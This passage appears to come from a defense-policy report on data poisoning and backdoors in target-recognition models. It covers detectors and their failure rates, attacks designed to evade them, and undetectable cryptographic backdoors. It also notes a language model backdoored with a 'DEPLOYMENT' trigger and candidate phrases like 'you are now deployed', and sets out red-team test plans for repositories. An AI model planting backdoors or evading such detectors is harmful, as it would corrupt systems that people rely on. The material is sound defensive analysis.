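These checks are unlikely to find pictures with tiny alterations and correct labels, but statistical tests on learned features might. Before a neural network assigns a label, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a network uses different features to give clean and poisoned pictures the same label. It labels a real fishing boat from the features of a fishing boat, but it gives a poisoned frigate that label from the features of a frigate plus the painted symbol. The features of the two kinds of picture may therefore form separate groups.

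One way to look for such groups is a method called spectral signatures. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* introduced it for pictures, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process computer code. The tester trains a model on the suspect data and takes the features R(x) of every picture x that has a given label. The next step is to subtract their average, R̄, and find the direction v in which the features vary most. Each picture then gets the score

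s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

The tester removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains the model again. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that this step often removed every corrupted example in the original experiments. The error rate on pictures with the trigger fell to within 1 percent of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

The method assumes that the poisoned pictures are far enough from the honest ones to determine v. Suppose a share ε of the pictures with one label is poisoned, and the average features of the poisoned and honest pictures are a distance d apart. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If honest pictures have a standard deviation of σ in every direction, the added variance exceeds the natural variance only if

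d > σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

If 500 of 20,000 pictures labelled "fishing boat" are poisoned, the gap has to be about 6.4σ. If only 50 are poisoned, it has to be about 20σ, so the test is much less sensitive when poison is scarcer.

Activation clustering also starts with a model trained on the suspect data. For each label, the tester compresses the features to a few dimensions and splits the pictures into two groups with k-means. This procedure chooses two centres, assigns each picture to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

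*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the tester still has to decide whether the split means anything. Clean pictures of fishing boats, for example, might split into boats at sea and boats in harbour. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried to tell clean sets of pictures from sets with backdoor samples by how well the two groups separated. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with backdoor samples. The backdoors in that test had arisen in normally trained models without an attacker, so planted ones may be easier to separate.

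### Attacks designed to blend in

An attacker who knows about these tests can try to keep the two groups together. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that many existing attacks produced separate groups, then designed attacks that didn't. They added some pictures that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels, which weakened the link between trigger and label so that the model could not rely on the trigger alone. They also varied the trigger in the training pictures. Defenses that depended on separate groups performed poorly against these attacks.

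Attackers fared worse in later tests. *RPP* (2026) compared detectors on ten attacks, including two by Qi and colleagues. The table gives the share of poisoned pictures each detector caught and, after the slash, the share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch, false labels) | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% |
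| WaNet (slight warping of the picture) | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% |
| Adap-Blend (by Qi and colleagues) | 83.6% / 8.2% | 88.0% / 9.3% |
| Narcissus (correct labels) | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% |

Both methods caught most of the poison from Adap-Blend, though they also flagged many clean pictures. They did far worse against Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct. Activation clustering flagged a larger share of the clean pictures than of the poisoned ones, so picking pictures at random would have worked better. Another detector, ASSET, caught 92.1 percent of the Narcissus pictures but only 52.9 percent from an attack called Sleeper Agent. The best detector therefore depends on the attack, which a tester may not know in advance.

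An earlier attack with correct labels gave similar results. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers told the spectral test which class was poisoned. They gave it 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and set its threshold to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned pictures, and for the best pair it found almost half. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE, a more sensitive version of the test, worked on pictures of house numbers but could not separate the poison in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

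In *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025), two other established methods of cleaning datasets hardly ever flagged clean pictures but typically missed 20 to 25 percent of the poisoned ones. The poisoning rates were 5 to 15 percent, at least a hundred times the 0.05 percent in the invented repository.

Text filters can also look for the wrong kind of anomaly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text a language model finds hard to predict. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, it caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples in one benchmark and none of those with triggers based on meaning. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. A second filter flagged examples on which the model made large errors, but the model's errors were almost always smaller on poisoned examples than on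 clean ones. A tester who looked for unusually small errors would have found nearly all the poisoned examples, but the next attack may not leave the same pattern.

### Ten thousand flags

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose the invented repository holds 500 poisoned records among 1,000,000, and a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean records.

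| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,445 | 989,555 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the flagged records are poisoned. At 30 seconds each, annotators could review all 10,445 in about 87 hours, which is practical, though they would probably miss any invisible alterations. The 50 poisoned records that were not flagged could still spoil a rare class if they all belonged to it.

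A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic, because the two methods in the *RPP* table wrongly flagged between 2.8 and 26.7 percent of clean pictures. In the best case, activation clustering against BadNets would flag about 28,500 records in the invented repository, 489 of them poisoned. Against Narcissus, it would flag about 267,000 and find only 46 or 47 of the 500 poisoned records.

Deleting every picture a detector flags would also be risky. Losing 1 percent of ordinary pictures does little harm, but the few unpoisoned pictures of a rare missile boat may be statistical outliers and so be flagged more often. It is safer to set the flagged pictures aside until someone has compared them with another source.

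A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it had the same error rates, and a record counted as suspect only when both detectors flagged it, they would flag 405 poisoned records and about 100 clean ones, so 80 percent of the flagged records would be poisoned. But the pair would miss 95 poisoned records, compared with 50 for one detector. Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on the same gap between groups, so they are likely to fail together. Pairing one of them with a blind relabelling or a radar track would be more useful.

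### Inspecting finished models

A program that buys a finished model may have no training data to screen. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started its TrojAI program in 2020 mainly for this situation. Finding poisoned records in a dataset was outside TrojAI's initial scope, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research teams wrote detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

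The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has a reference set of similar models, which a weapon program may not have. Trigger inversion chooses a label and searches for a small change to the input, such as a patch, that makes the model give that label to many different pictures. Any such change may be a trigger. This approach was arguably the more successful in the program, but it needs much more computing.

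NIST measured performance partly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best trigger-inversion results were between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers, 1.00 in a round on language models, and only 0.71 in a round on models that classify network traffic.

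The results for object detectors matter most for target recognition. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one detector, against a time limit of 10 minutes, because they had to consider every pair of object classes and every possible position of the patch. ODSCAN, a scanner built by a team led from Purdue University, took a few minutes per model. It first picks the most likely pairs of classes, then concentrates on the boxes in the picture where the model's output is starting to change. On 594 models, of which 290 had backdoors, its average accuracy was 94 percent, compared with 61 percent for scanners adapted from image classifiers. It looks for compact patches, so it would suit a trigger such as a painted symbol but not a change to the whole scene.

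About half the models in that test had backdoors, a much higher share than a weapon program should expect. If 20 of 1,000 models are backdoored and a scanner correctly classifies 94 percent of each kind, it will flag about 19 backdoored models and 59 clean ones. Roughly three-quarters of its alarms will be false.

Some of those false alarms may reveal real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural trojans" by learning a shortcut from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut without poisoning anything. A program office should investigate these alarms even if it concludes nobody attacked the data.

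Detectors that did well in one TrojAI round often did badly on models from another. Reese and colleagues also found the detectors very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the type of trigger. A good TrojAI score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a recognizer that a contractor trained with its own settings.

Detectors also did worse on weak backdoors. The official rounds generally used backdoors that worked most of the time. Testers took four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on a small set of language models with less reliable backdoors. The worst result was close to random guessing. Detectors for question-answering models lost much less, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of under 0.05. An attacker who needs only occasional success may therefore be harder to catch, though not in every type of model.

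Low poisoning rates also make poisoned models harder to detect. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that the original papers on several model detectors used much higher poisoning rates than its own main tests and reported much higher detection rates. When the researchers raised the rate to 10 percent, one existing detector found 98 percent of models poisoned with WaNet and 66 percent of those poisoned with another attack, Bpp. Testers should not expect the same results at a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent.

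Work since TrojAI has produced encouraging results for language models and models that combine text with pictures. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. In *HalluProbe* (2026), a method for text-and-picture models detected 23 of 24 poisoned models in the setting where the attack was least reliable.

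A search may also find phrases that resemble a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a language model that repeated a hostile phrase when a prompt began with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The search found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst could use these phrases as leads, but a tester who only checked the model's output for each one would have passed the model.

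### Training separate models and taking a vote

A program can limit the effect of each poisoned record without having to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate partitions, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each record determines its partition, so an inserted record can influence only one model.

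Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 700 votes for "frigate", 200 for "fishing boat" and 100 for other labels. An attacker who controls m models can at worst move m votes from "frigate" to "fishing boat". "Frigate" is certain to win as long as

700 − m > 200 + m, or m < 250.

At m = 250 the vote is tied at 450 each. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) restates the rule that the label with the lower number in the list of classes wins a tie. The vote therefore withstands 250 changes if "frigate" comes before "fishing boat" in the list, and 249 if it comes after.

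This calculation assumes that each altered record affects one partition. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions, so replacing a record counts as two changes. If the new version has a different hash, it may land in a different partition and affect two models. The guarantee would then cover only about 125 altered records. Managers could avoid this by assigning partitions using a record number that doesn't change when someone edits the picture or label.

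Either way, 500 poisoned records exceed the guarantee for a program that trains on the whole repository. If each record affected only one partition, the guarantee would cover program B for this picture, since it would receive an average of 200 poisoned records, but not program A, which would receive an average of 300. Exceeding the guarantee does not mean that the attack succeeds, because the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned record is enough to control a model's vote. If 500 records fell at random into 1,000 partitions, they would reach about 394, mostly one or two at a time, and few models would probably learn a backdoor from so few records.

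The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes adding the trigger to a picture would not fool models trained on clean data. The models also have to be independent. If all 1,000 start from the same poisoned base model, the attacker may control every vote.

Accuracy suffers because each model learns from so little data. With 1,000 partitions, each model would train on 1,000 of the invented repository's pictures, only about 100 of them ships. If the repository held 600 pictures of a missile boat, more than half of the models would train on none of them. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 inserted records for simple handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10's small photographs. Military imagery is probably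 at least as hard as CIFAR-10.

Training one model on each of 1,000 small shares of the data takes roughly as much computing as training a single model on all of it, provided that the models have the same design and go through their data the same number of times. Using the 1,000 models takes far more computing than using one, because the weapon has to run all of them on every picture, which a small drone could not do. But the repository's managers could run the vote on their own computers and use it to find labels that differ from what most of the models predict.

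Levine and Feizi also offer a version for attacks that change only labels. Each model learns from all the pictures but sees only the labels in its own partition. This should preserve more accuracy and would suit the threat from the invented repository's import account. But because every model has to process all the pictures, training could take up to 1,000 times as much computation.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a stronger guarantee by using each record to train several models in a planned way. Much larger improvements may be impossible, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defense if its unproven conjecture is true and each model makes the best possible use of its data.

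### What no test can find

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, however good the scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can build one from a digital signature. The trainer keeps a private key and adds a hidden check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Nobody else can produce a valid signature, so a tester could try inputs for years without setting off the backdoor.

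A tester who could read the model's parameters might notice the added check. But for certain training methods that rely on random features, the paper describes a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The trainer uses the prescribed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers.

These results assume that the attacker controls at least part of training and that standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. They therefore apply to a dishonest contractor or base-model vendor. An annotator who can only change labels has less control over the model.

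Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an annotator cannot plant a trigger with this kind of protection. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it too by repeating the training. In tests on language models, both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret rule for the trigger was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

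The proof offers limited reassurance because it assumes that the defender already has examples with and without the trigger, which a tester normally lacks until after an attack. It also excludes training pictures altered to suit the trigger, so it may not cover attacks like the one with the poisoned frogs. Kaneko adds that reconstructing a trigger is a different problem from detecting that a model has one.

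*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without some assumption about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. If dozens of fishing boats carry the same painted symbol, an analyst cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the boats belong to a cooperative or to a navy preparing a deception. Khaddaj and colleagues can detect backdoors with a guarantee if they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, but an attacker may be able to choose a weaker trigger.

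### Test pictures from the same repository

Developers often set aside part of a dataset for testing. If they do this with a poisoned repository, the test may hide the attack. Suppose program C tests its model on 10,000 pictures drawn at random from the invented repository. On average, five of them are poisoned. The test marks a backdoored model right when it gives those five the attacker's labels, and marks a sound model wrong when it names the ships correctly. The test therefore slightly favours the backdoored model, by a margin too small to notice.

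The effect is larger for a rare class. If someone has relabelled half the missile boats as patrol boats, a model that recognises every missile boat will appear to be wrong about half of them. The developers may conclude that the two types are hard to tell apart and choose a model that has learned the false labels.

A clean test set would expose the false labels but could miss a backdoor, which may leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. Buying a ready-made test is not a complete solution either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows that public benchmarks, and the training data offered to improve scores on them, can be sources of poison.

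A program therefore needs some test pictures and labels from outside the repository. Nobody who can write to the repository should be able to change them or see which ships they show.

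## Testing the repository in a cyber assessment

Test pictures from outside the repository can show that a model is damaged, but not how easily someone could damage the next one. To learn that, a tester has to try adding test records to the repository, with the owner's permission, and see whether anyone blocks the attempt. The US military already runs cyber tests that could include this. But officials wrote the rules for those tests mainly for weapon systems, and a shared repository can easily fall outside them.

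### Cooperative and adversarial tests

US operational cyber testing has two phases. One is a cooperative vulnerability assessment, in which testers work openly with the system's owner. They scan the software, examine its settings and try to get past its protections under conditions agreed with the owner. At the invented repository, they could go through the table of writers with the managers and confirm that the import account can overwrite every label.

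In an adversarial assessment, a red team (testers who play the enemy) attacks while ordinary users carry out a realistic mission. This shows what an enemy could do to the mission, and whether the staff notice, respond and recover. At a repository, the staff include annotators and managers as well as network defenders.

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual that replaced a 2018 memorandum on cyber testing. It comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports the results to Congress. Programs must repeat cooperative tests for each acquisition decision, but whether they must repeat adversarial tests depends on how they are buying the system. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*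 (Jamison, 2026) reports that the earlier tests done during development have had their own manual since March 2026.

Testers must also consider what access the attacker starts with and test each case that applies: no access, access to the network only, or access to both the network and the equipment. An annotator has network access, and a cloud administrator may also have access to the equipment. The foreign navy that stages scenes for a patrol aircraft has neither, so testers would miss it if they assumed that an attacker without access was harmless.

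### What DOT&E asks of AI systems

DOT&E's rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. Lt. Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, still treated it as the governing document in April 2026. DOT&E had announced a month earlier that it would overhaul its test manuals, so a program office should check for a newer version before writing a test plan.

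In its AI manual, the department requires testers to include data poisoning when they test how well an AI system survives attack. In the general manual, it only tells them to "consider" poisoning as part of the system's attack surface. The department also defines poisoning in the AI manual to include tampering with test data, which covers an attacker who alters the pictures a program uses to check its model.

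A binding manual requires program managers to give testers access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. It also requires test plans to explain how the training and test data differ, for instance in provenance. A tester who wants label histories and training logs can cite the manual, which is a stronger basis for the request than the advice in the department's tailoring guide.

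The Department of Defense requires a set of test data that shares no item with the training data and that the developers never see. Program C could apparently comply by testing on pictures from the invented repository that it had not trained on, but whoever poisoned the training data could have altered those pictures too. The manual does not clearly require test pictures or labels from outside the repository, so a tester has to insist on them.

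The manual covers models that learn from labelled examples, such as a ship recognizer, but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It would therefore not cover most of the software agents that offices build on the War Data Platform.

It is less clear whether the manual covers a repository. The department defines an AI-enabled system as any data system or tool that operates "in whole or in part, using AI". The invented repository might qualify because a model sets 300,000 of its labels. A repository labeled entirely by people probably would not qualify, even if it fed five target recognizers.

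### The 2025 staff cuts

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any functions not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office had 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its Cyber Assessment Program fell from 10 positions to 5 and then recovered to 9, so it lost a smaller share of its positions than the office as a whole.

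GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The cuts also affected outside help. CBS News reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that does much of DOT&E's analysis, had decided to reduce its workforce.

DOT&E's oversight list also shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Employees gave GAO several reasons, including cancelled or merged programs and internal decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A program that leaves the list must still follow the manuals, but DOT&E no longer has to approve its test plans. If a target recognizer left the list, one fewer office could object to a test plan that omitted poisoning.

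The effect of the cuts on the quality of testing is not yet visible. DOT&E judged testing adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it evaluated in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, which is similar to its ratings in the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended in September 2025, and programs had presumably planned most of those tests before the cuts.

Two other points in the annual report are more relevant to repositories. DOT&E listed networks and subsystems that were "off-limits to cyber testing" among the limitations it found. It also recommended cyber assessments of relevant supply chains and of software factories, the shared facilities where defense programs build their code. A shared repository supplies training data to a model much as a software factory supplies code, so a tester can reasonably cite this recommendation when asking to include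 a repository in an assessment.

Skilled testers are scarce. In its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E called for more cyber red teams and more expertise in cloud systems and AI, both of which a team would need to test a repository. Under Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, the defense secretary must send Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

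### The office that orders the test and the office that owns the data

The manager of each acquisition program pays for its cyber tests, finds the red team and makes the necessary equipment available. But the manager of program C does not own the invented repository and cannot order its managers to let a red team in. The repository's managers have to protect it, though they may have no weapon program that would require an operational test. Both sides can therefore meet their obligations without anyone testing whether poisoned data can pass from the repository into C's model.

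Existing rules do not rule out such a test. In the general manual, the Department of Defense asks testers to evaluate a system's dependence on outside infrastructure and services, and the trust between them. A program could use this to justify including a repository in the test, or it could read only the repository's security documents and count that as the evaluation.

The timing of the attack makes it easier to leave the repository out of the assessment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) says that an operational cyber test may include "other systems that input or exchange information with the system under test". A navigation satellite fits this description while a missile is flying, but a training repository does not, because it supplied its data months earlier and has no connection to the missile. Testers who list only the systems active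 during a mission will miss it.

DOT&E could put a large repository on its oversight list in its own right. One criterion for the list is strong interest from Congress or the department, and a platform like the War Data Platform could meet it. If DOT&E doesn't list the repository, the program offices and the repository's owner have to agree on who will test it, and they have three main options.

A single test for all users takes the least red-team time. If testing the invented repository takes a red team three weeks, five separate tests would take fifteen, and DOT&E already says there are too few teams. A single team can also examine the routes that all five programs depend on, such as the import account, without five groups of testers disturbing the same annotators. But any weakness the team misses is missed for every program. If the team has a 60 percent chance of finding a weakness, there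 is a 40 percent chance that all five programs rely on a test that missed it. Five teams with the same chance, working independently, would all miss it only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵), although teams that follow the same manual are likely to overlook some of the same things.

The services may also refuse to accept one another's results. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, writes that each service sets its own standards of evidence for AI, and that one service's certification of a model carries no presumptive weight with another. He is describing models, but an Army program might treat an Air Force test of a repository the same way. The programs can reduce this risk by agreeing on the method and the pass mark before the test begins.

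Separate tests cost more, but they cover what happens after data leaves the repository, which a test of the central repository would not. Program D, for example, might train on a contractor's copy, select only ship pictures or add labels from another firm. Its testers can follow the data into the training set and the finished model.

Relying on the owner's evidence is the quickest option, and sometimes the only practical one for a repository that belongs to an ally or a company. The owner knows the system best and can export a month's logs in an afternoon. But an owner who wants to keep customers has little reason to look hard for weaknesses, and may offer evidence about something else, as with the War Data Platform's financial audit. A program office should ask for raw results, including failed checks, rather than a summary.

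The best arrangement for the hypothetical repository is probably one independent test a year, paid for jointly by its users, plus a small test by each program of how it selects and labels data. The repository owner's logs would help plan both. A model that recognizes rare classes would justify a separate full test if it is used in a weapon that fires with little human review.

### Sections 1512 and 1513

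The defense act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the defense secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The text, published as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from corruption and unauthorized manipulation. The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report the findings to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026.

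Section 1512 lists supply chain attacks and model tampering, among other threats, but does not name data poisoning. The list is not exhaustive, so the policy could cover poisoning. Under a lenient reading, a policy that dealt only with stolen models and malicious prompts might also satisfy the section.

Congress did name poisoning in section 1513, which orders a security framework for AI that the department acquires. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insider threats and supply-chain risks such as "counterfeit parts or data poisoning". The section's definition of AI technology includes the data that developers use to build a system. The department must change its procurement rules so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host such technology follow the framework.

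The new contract rules would therefore cover a company that hosts a training repository under a defense contract, but not a repository that government staff run on government computers. The framework itself could still apply to the government-run repository, since it is supposed to cover all relevant aspects of the department's AI security. Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of more security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It sets no deadline for finishing the framework, but requires a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026.

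The sources discussed here do not show whether the department met these deadlines. The law does not require it to publish the policy, the review or the status update, so all three may exist without being public. A program office can ask the department's chief information officer for the policy and check whether it mentions training data.

Mondaq reports that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, also gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to develop standard methods for testing national security AI. If these methods include a test for shared data, the services might also become more willing to accept one another's results. It is again unclear whether the agencies finished on time.

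The January 2026 order, by contrast, lets Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waive test requirements that are not in statute. It also tells Department of War staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The board cannot waive sections 1512 and 1513, or the older statutes that require operational testing of major weapons. The AI manual is department policy, however, so the board could presumably let a program skip the poisoning test, though the program would still have to complete the operational test required by law. The board could probably also excuse a program from any standards the department writes under section 1512, because Congress requires that testing standards exist, but the standards themselves would be policy. Nothing published so far shows that the board has waived a poisoning test. A program office that wants protection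 from a future waiver can write the test into its contract.

### Setting up a safe test

A repository test must not poison a real model. The people running it should therefore settle the limits before they touch any data.

The testers begin with a written plan, signed by the repository's owner, the cloud company and the five programs. It states which routes the testers may use, how many records they may add, who can stop the test and who will restore the system afterwards. The Department of Defense requires much of this in any cyber test plan, including agreements with whoever hosts the system. The department also requires that test tools cause no unintended harm. Only a few trusted people should know the dates, because annotators who know that a test is under way will check the data more carefully than usual.

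The managers then copy the whole repository, including its pictures, scripts, permissions and checks, to isolated computers. DOT&E has suggested something similar for the systems that military cyber forces use, so that testers can work on digital copies while the originals stay in service. The isolated computing environments, or "AI sandboxes", that Congress ordered in section 1534 might eventually be a good place for the copy.

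Scripts behave the same way in a copy of the repository as in the live one, but no annotators work in the copy. The managers can send part of the annotators' daily work to the copy and later transfer the genuine results to the live repository. If that is impractical, the testers can add records to the live repository, but only if the managers hold back every snapshot until all the test records are gone.

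The testers next prepare marked records that would not harm a model trained on them. One might be a genuine picture of a frigate with the correct label but a flight number that does not exist. The checks should catch the flight number, and a model trained on the picture by accident would only gain another correct example of a frigate. To test the checks on labels, the testers can mislabel objects that no recognizer needs to identify, such as a lighthouse labelled "water tower". They list every marked record's number, hash and picture fingerprint in a register that the repository's staff cannot open.

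The choice of defect limits what the test can show. Managers who catch false flight numbers may still miss false labels, and neither result would show whether they could catch the tiny changes used in the frog attack.

Some routes are too risky or too expensive to try, such as having an administrator erase real logs or hiring a foreign navy. For these, military testers use a "white card", a notice of a simulated event. They might tell the managers that an administrator has replaced 500 labels and erased the log, and the managers would then have to show how they would find out. This tests the managers' response but not whether the attack would work.

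### Counting what happens to the marked records

The testers measure four things for each record, because a repository can fail at one stage and succeed at another. Suppose they use the upload page to add 30 marked records to the copy of the invented repository.

| Question | What counts as yes | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the repository accept the record? | The record appears in the data | 30 of 30 |
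| Did anyone notice it? | A person or program reports it as suspicious | 0 of 30 |
| Did the repository keep it? | It is still there after the weekly cleaning | 27 of 30 |
| Did it reach training data? | It appears in a trial snapshot for program C | 7 of 30 |

The cleaning job deleted three records as duplicates. That does not count as noticing them, because nobody learned that someone had submitted records with false flight numbers. A report that arrives after the managers have released a snapshot may help an investigation, but it comes too late to protect the training run that uses that snapshot.

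A count of zero in a snapshot can occur by chance. Program C draws a quarter of the repository, so on average it should pick up about 7 of the 27 remaining records. Program E draws only 5 percent and has a 25 percent chance of picking up none (0.95²⁷), even if nothing protects it, so its testers should not credit its defenses for a count of zero.

The testers also need to count how many ordinary records the staff reported during the same weeks. A team that reports half of all records will catch many of the marked ones, but nobody could work with so many false alarms.

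### What 30 missed records prove

Nobody noticed any of the 30 records, but the true detection rate may still be above zero. Let p be the chance that someone notices a given marked record, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance that nobody notices any of the 30 is

(1 − p)³⁰.

If p were 10 percent, this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Such a result would be surprising, so p is probably lower. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which the chance of 30 misses is exactly 5 percent:

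p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The testers can therefore report with 95 percent confidence that the detection rate for this kind of record and this route is below about 10 percent. When none of n records is detected, the upper limit at this confidence level is approximately 3/n.

The same calculation can test whether a check works as designed. In the invented repository, a colleague relabels one picture in ten, so the check would catch 10 percent of false labels if the colleague always recognised them. If none of thirty false labels were caught, that would be fairly good evidence that the real rate is lower, perhaps because colleagues skip pictures when they are busy.

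Even with a detection rate below 10 percent, an attack that uses many records may be noticed. At a rate of 5 percent, someone would almost certainly notice at least one of 300 independently submitted records. At 1 percent, the chance of noticing at least one would still be about 95 percent. For an attack on a rare class with only ten records, the chance would be 40 percent at a rate of 5 percent and about 10 percent at a rate of 1 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the testers would need 299 marked records without a detection, ten times as many as in the example.

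If the staff noticed 12 of the 30, the estimated detection rate would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 23 to 59 percent. Even 30 detections out of 30 would show only that the rate is above about 90 percent. A program office should ask for the range as well as the estimate, because 12 out of 30 is compatible with both a fairly good check and a poor one.

These figures depend heavily on the trials being independent. If the testers upload all 30 records in one batch, a single reviewer may glance at the batch and approve everything. The result is then closer to one trial than to 30, and one failure to detect is compatible with a detection rate as high as 95 percent. Six batches of five, each passing or failing as a whole, give six trials and an upper limit on the detection rate of about 39 percent. The testers should spread the records over different days, accounts and reviewers,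 and mix them with ordinary work.

A script that accepts one picture with a false flight number will accept the next 29, so automatic checks are better tested with one example each of many defects. Repeated trials are more useful for testing people, whose attention varies.

The result also applies only to the route the testers used. The invented repository has eight kinds of writer, so sending 30 records through each route would take 240 records. The testers can save effort by starting with the routes that have no check, such as the import account, because a single accepted record is enough to prove that such a route is open.

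### Measuring the effect on a model

Marked records show whether an attacker could get data into training, but not what effect poisoned data would have on the model. The program can study that effect in the isolated copy, where no trained model can end up in a weapon by mistake.

The testers train two sets of models with the same settings, one on the clean data and the other on the same data plus a known amount of test poison. They compare the two sets on clean pictures and on the pictures that the poison should affect. Each set needs several models because training on the same inputs can produce different models, as the Department of Defense points out in the AI manual. If one poisoned model does worse than one clean model, the cause may be chance.

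A program can repeat the comparison with different amounts of poison to find out how many poisoned records would damage its own recognizer, a figure missing from the published research. For program C, this might show that 100 records have no measurable effect but 400 do. The managers could then judge whether their checks would catch someone submitting 400.

The computers used for this work should have no connection to the repository or to the programs' networks. Afterwards, the testers destroy the poisoned data and models but keep a list of the files' hashes so that anyone can recognise a stray copy. The results need protection too, because an enemy could learn from them how much poison to use.

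### What the report must contain

The Department of Defense's general manual sets out what a cyber test report must include. Testers must describe every action they took, successful or not, with its time, source, target, tool and level of access. They must give evidence for each successful attack and explain its root cause. They must state which actions the defenders prevented or detected, who detected them and how, how long it took, and which alarms were false. They must also report how well the system recovered, every departure from the approved plan, and every white card with its effect on the results.

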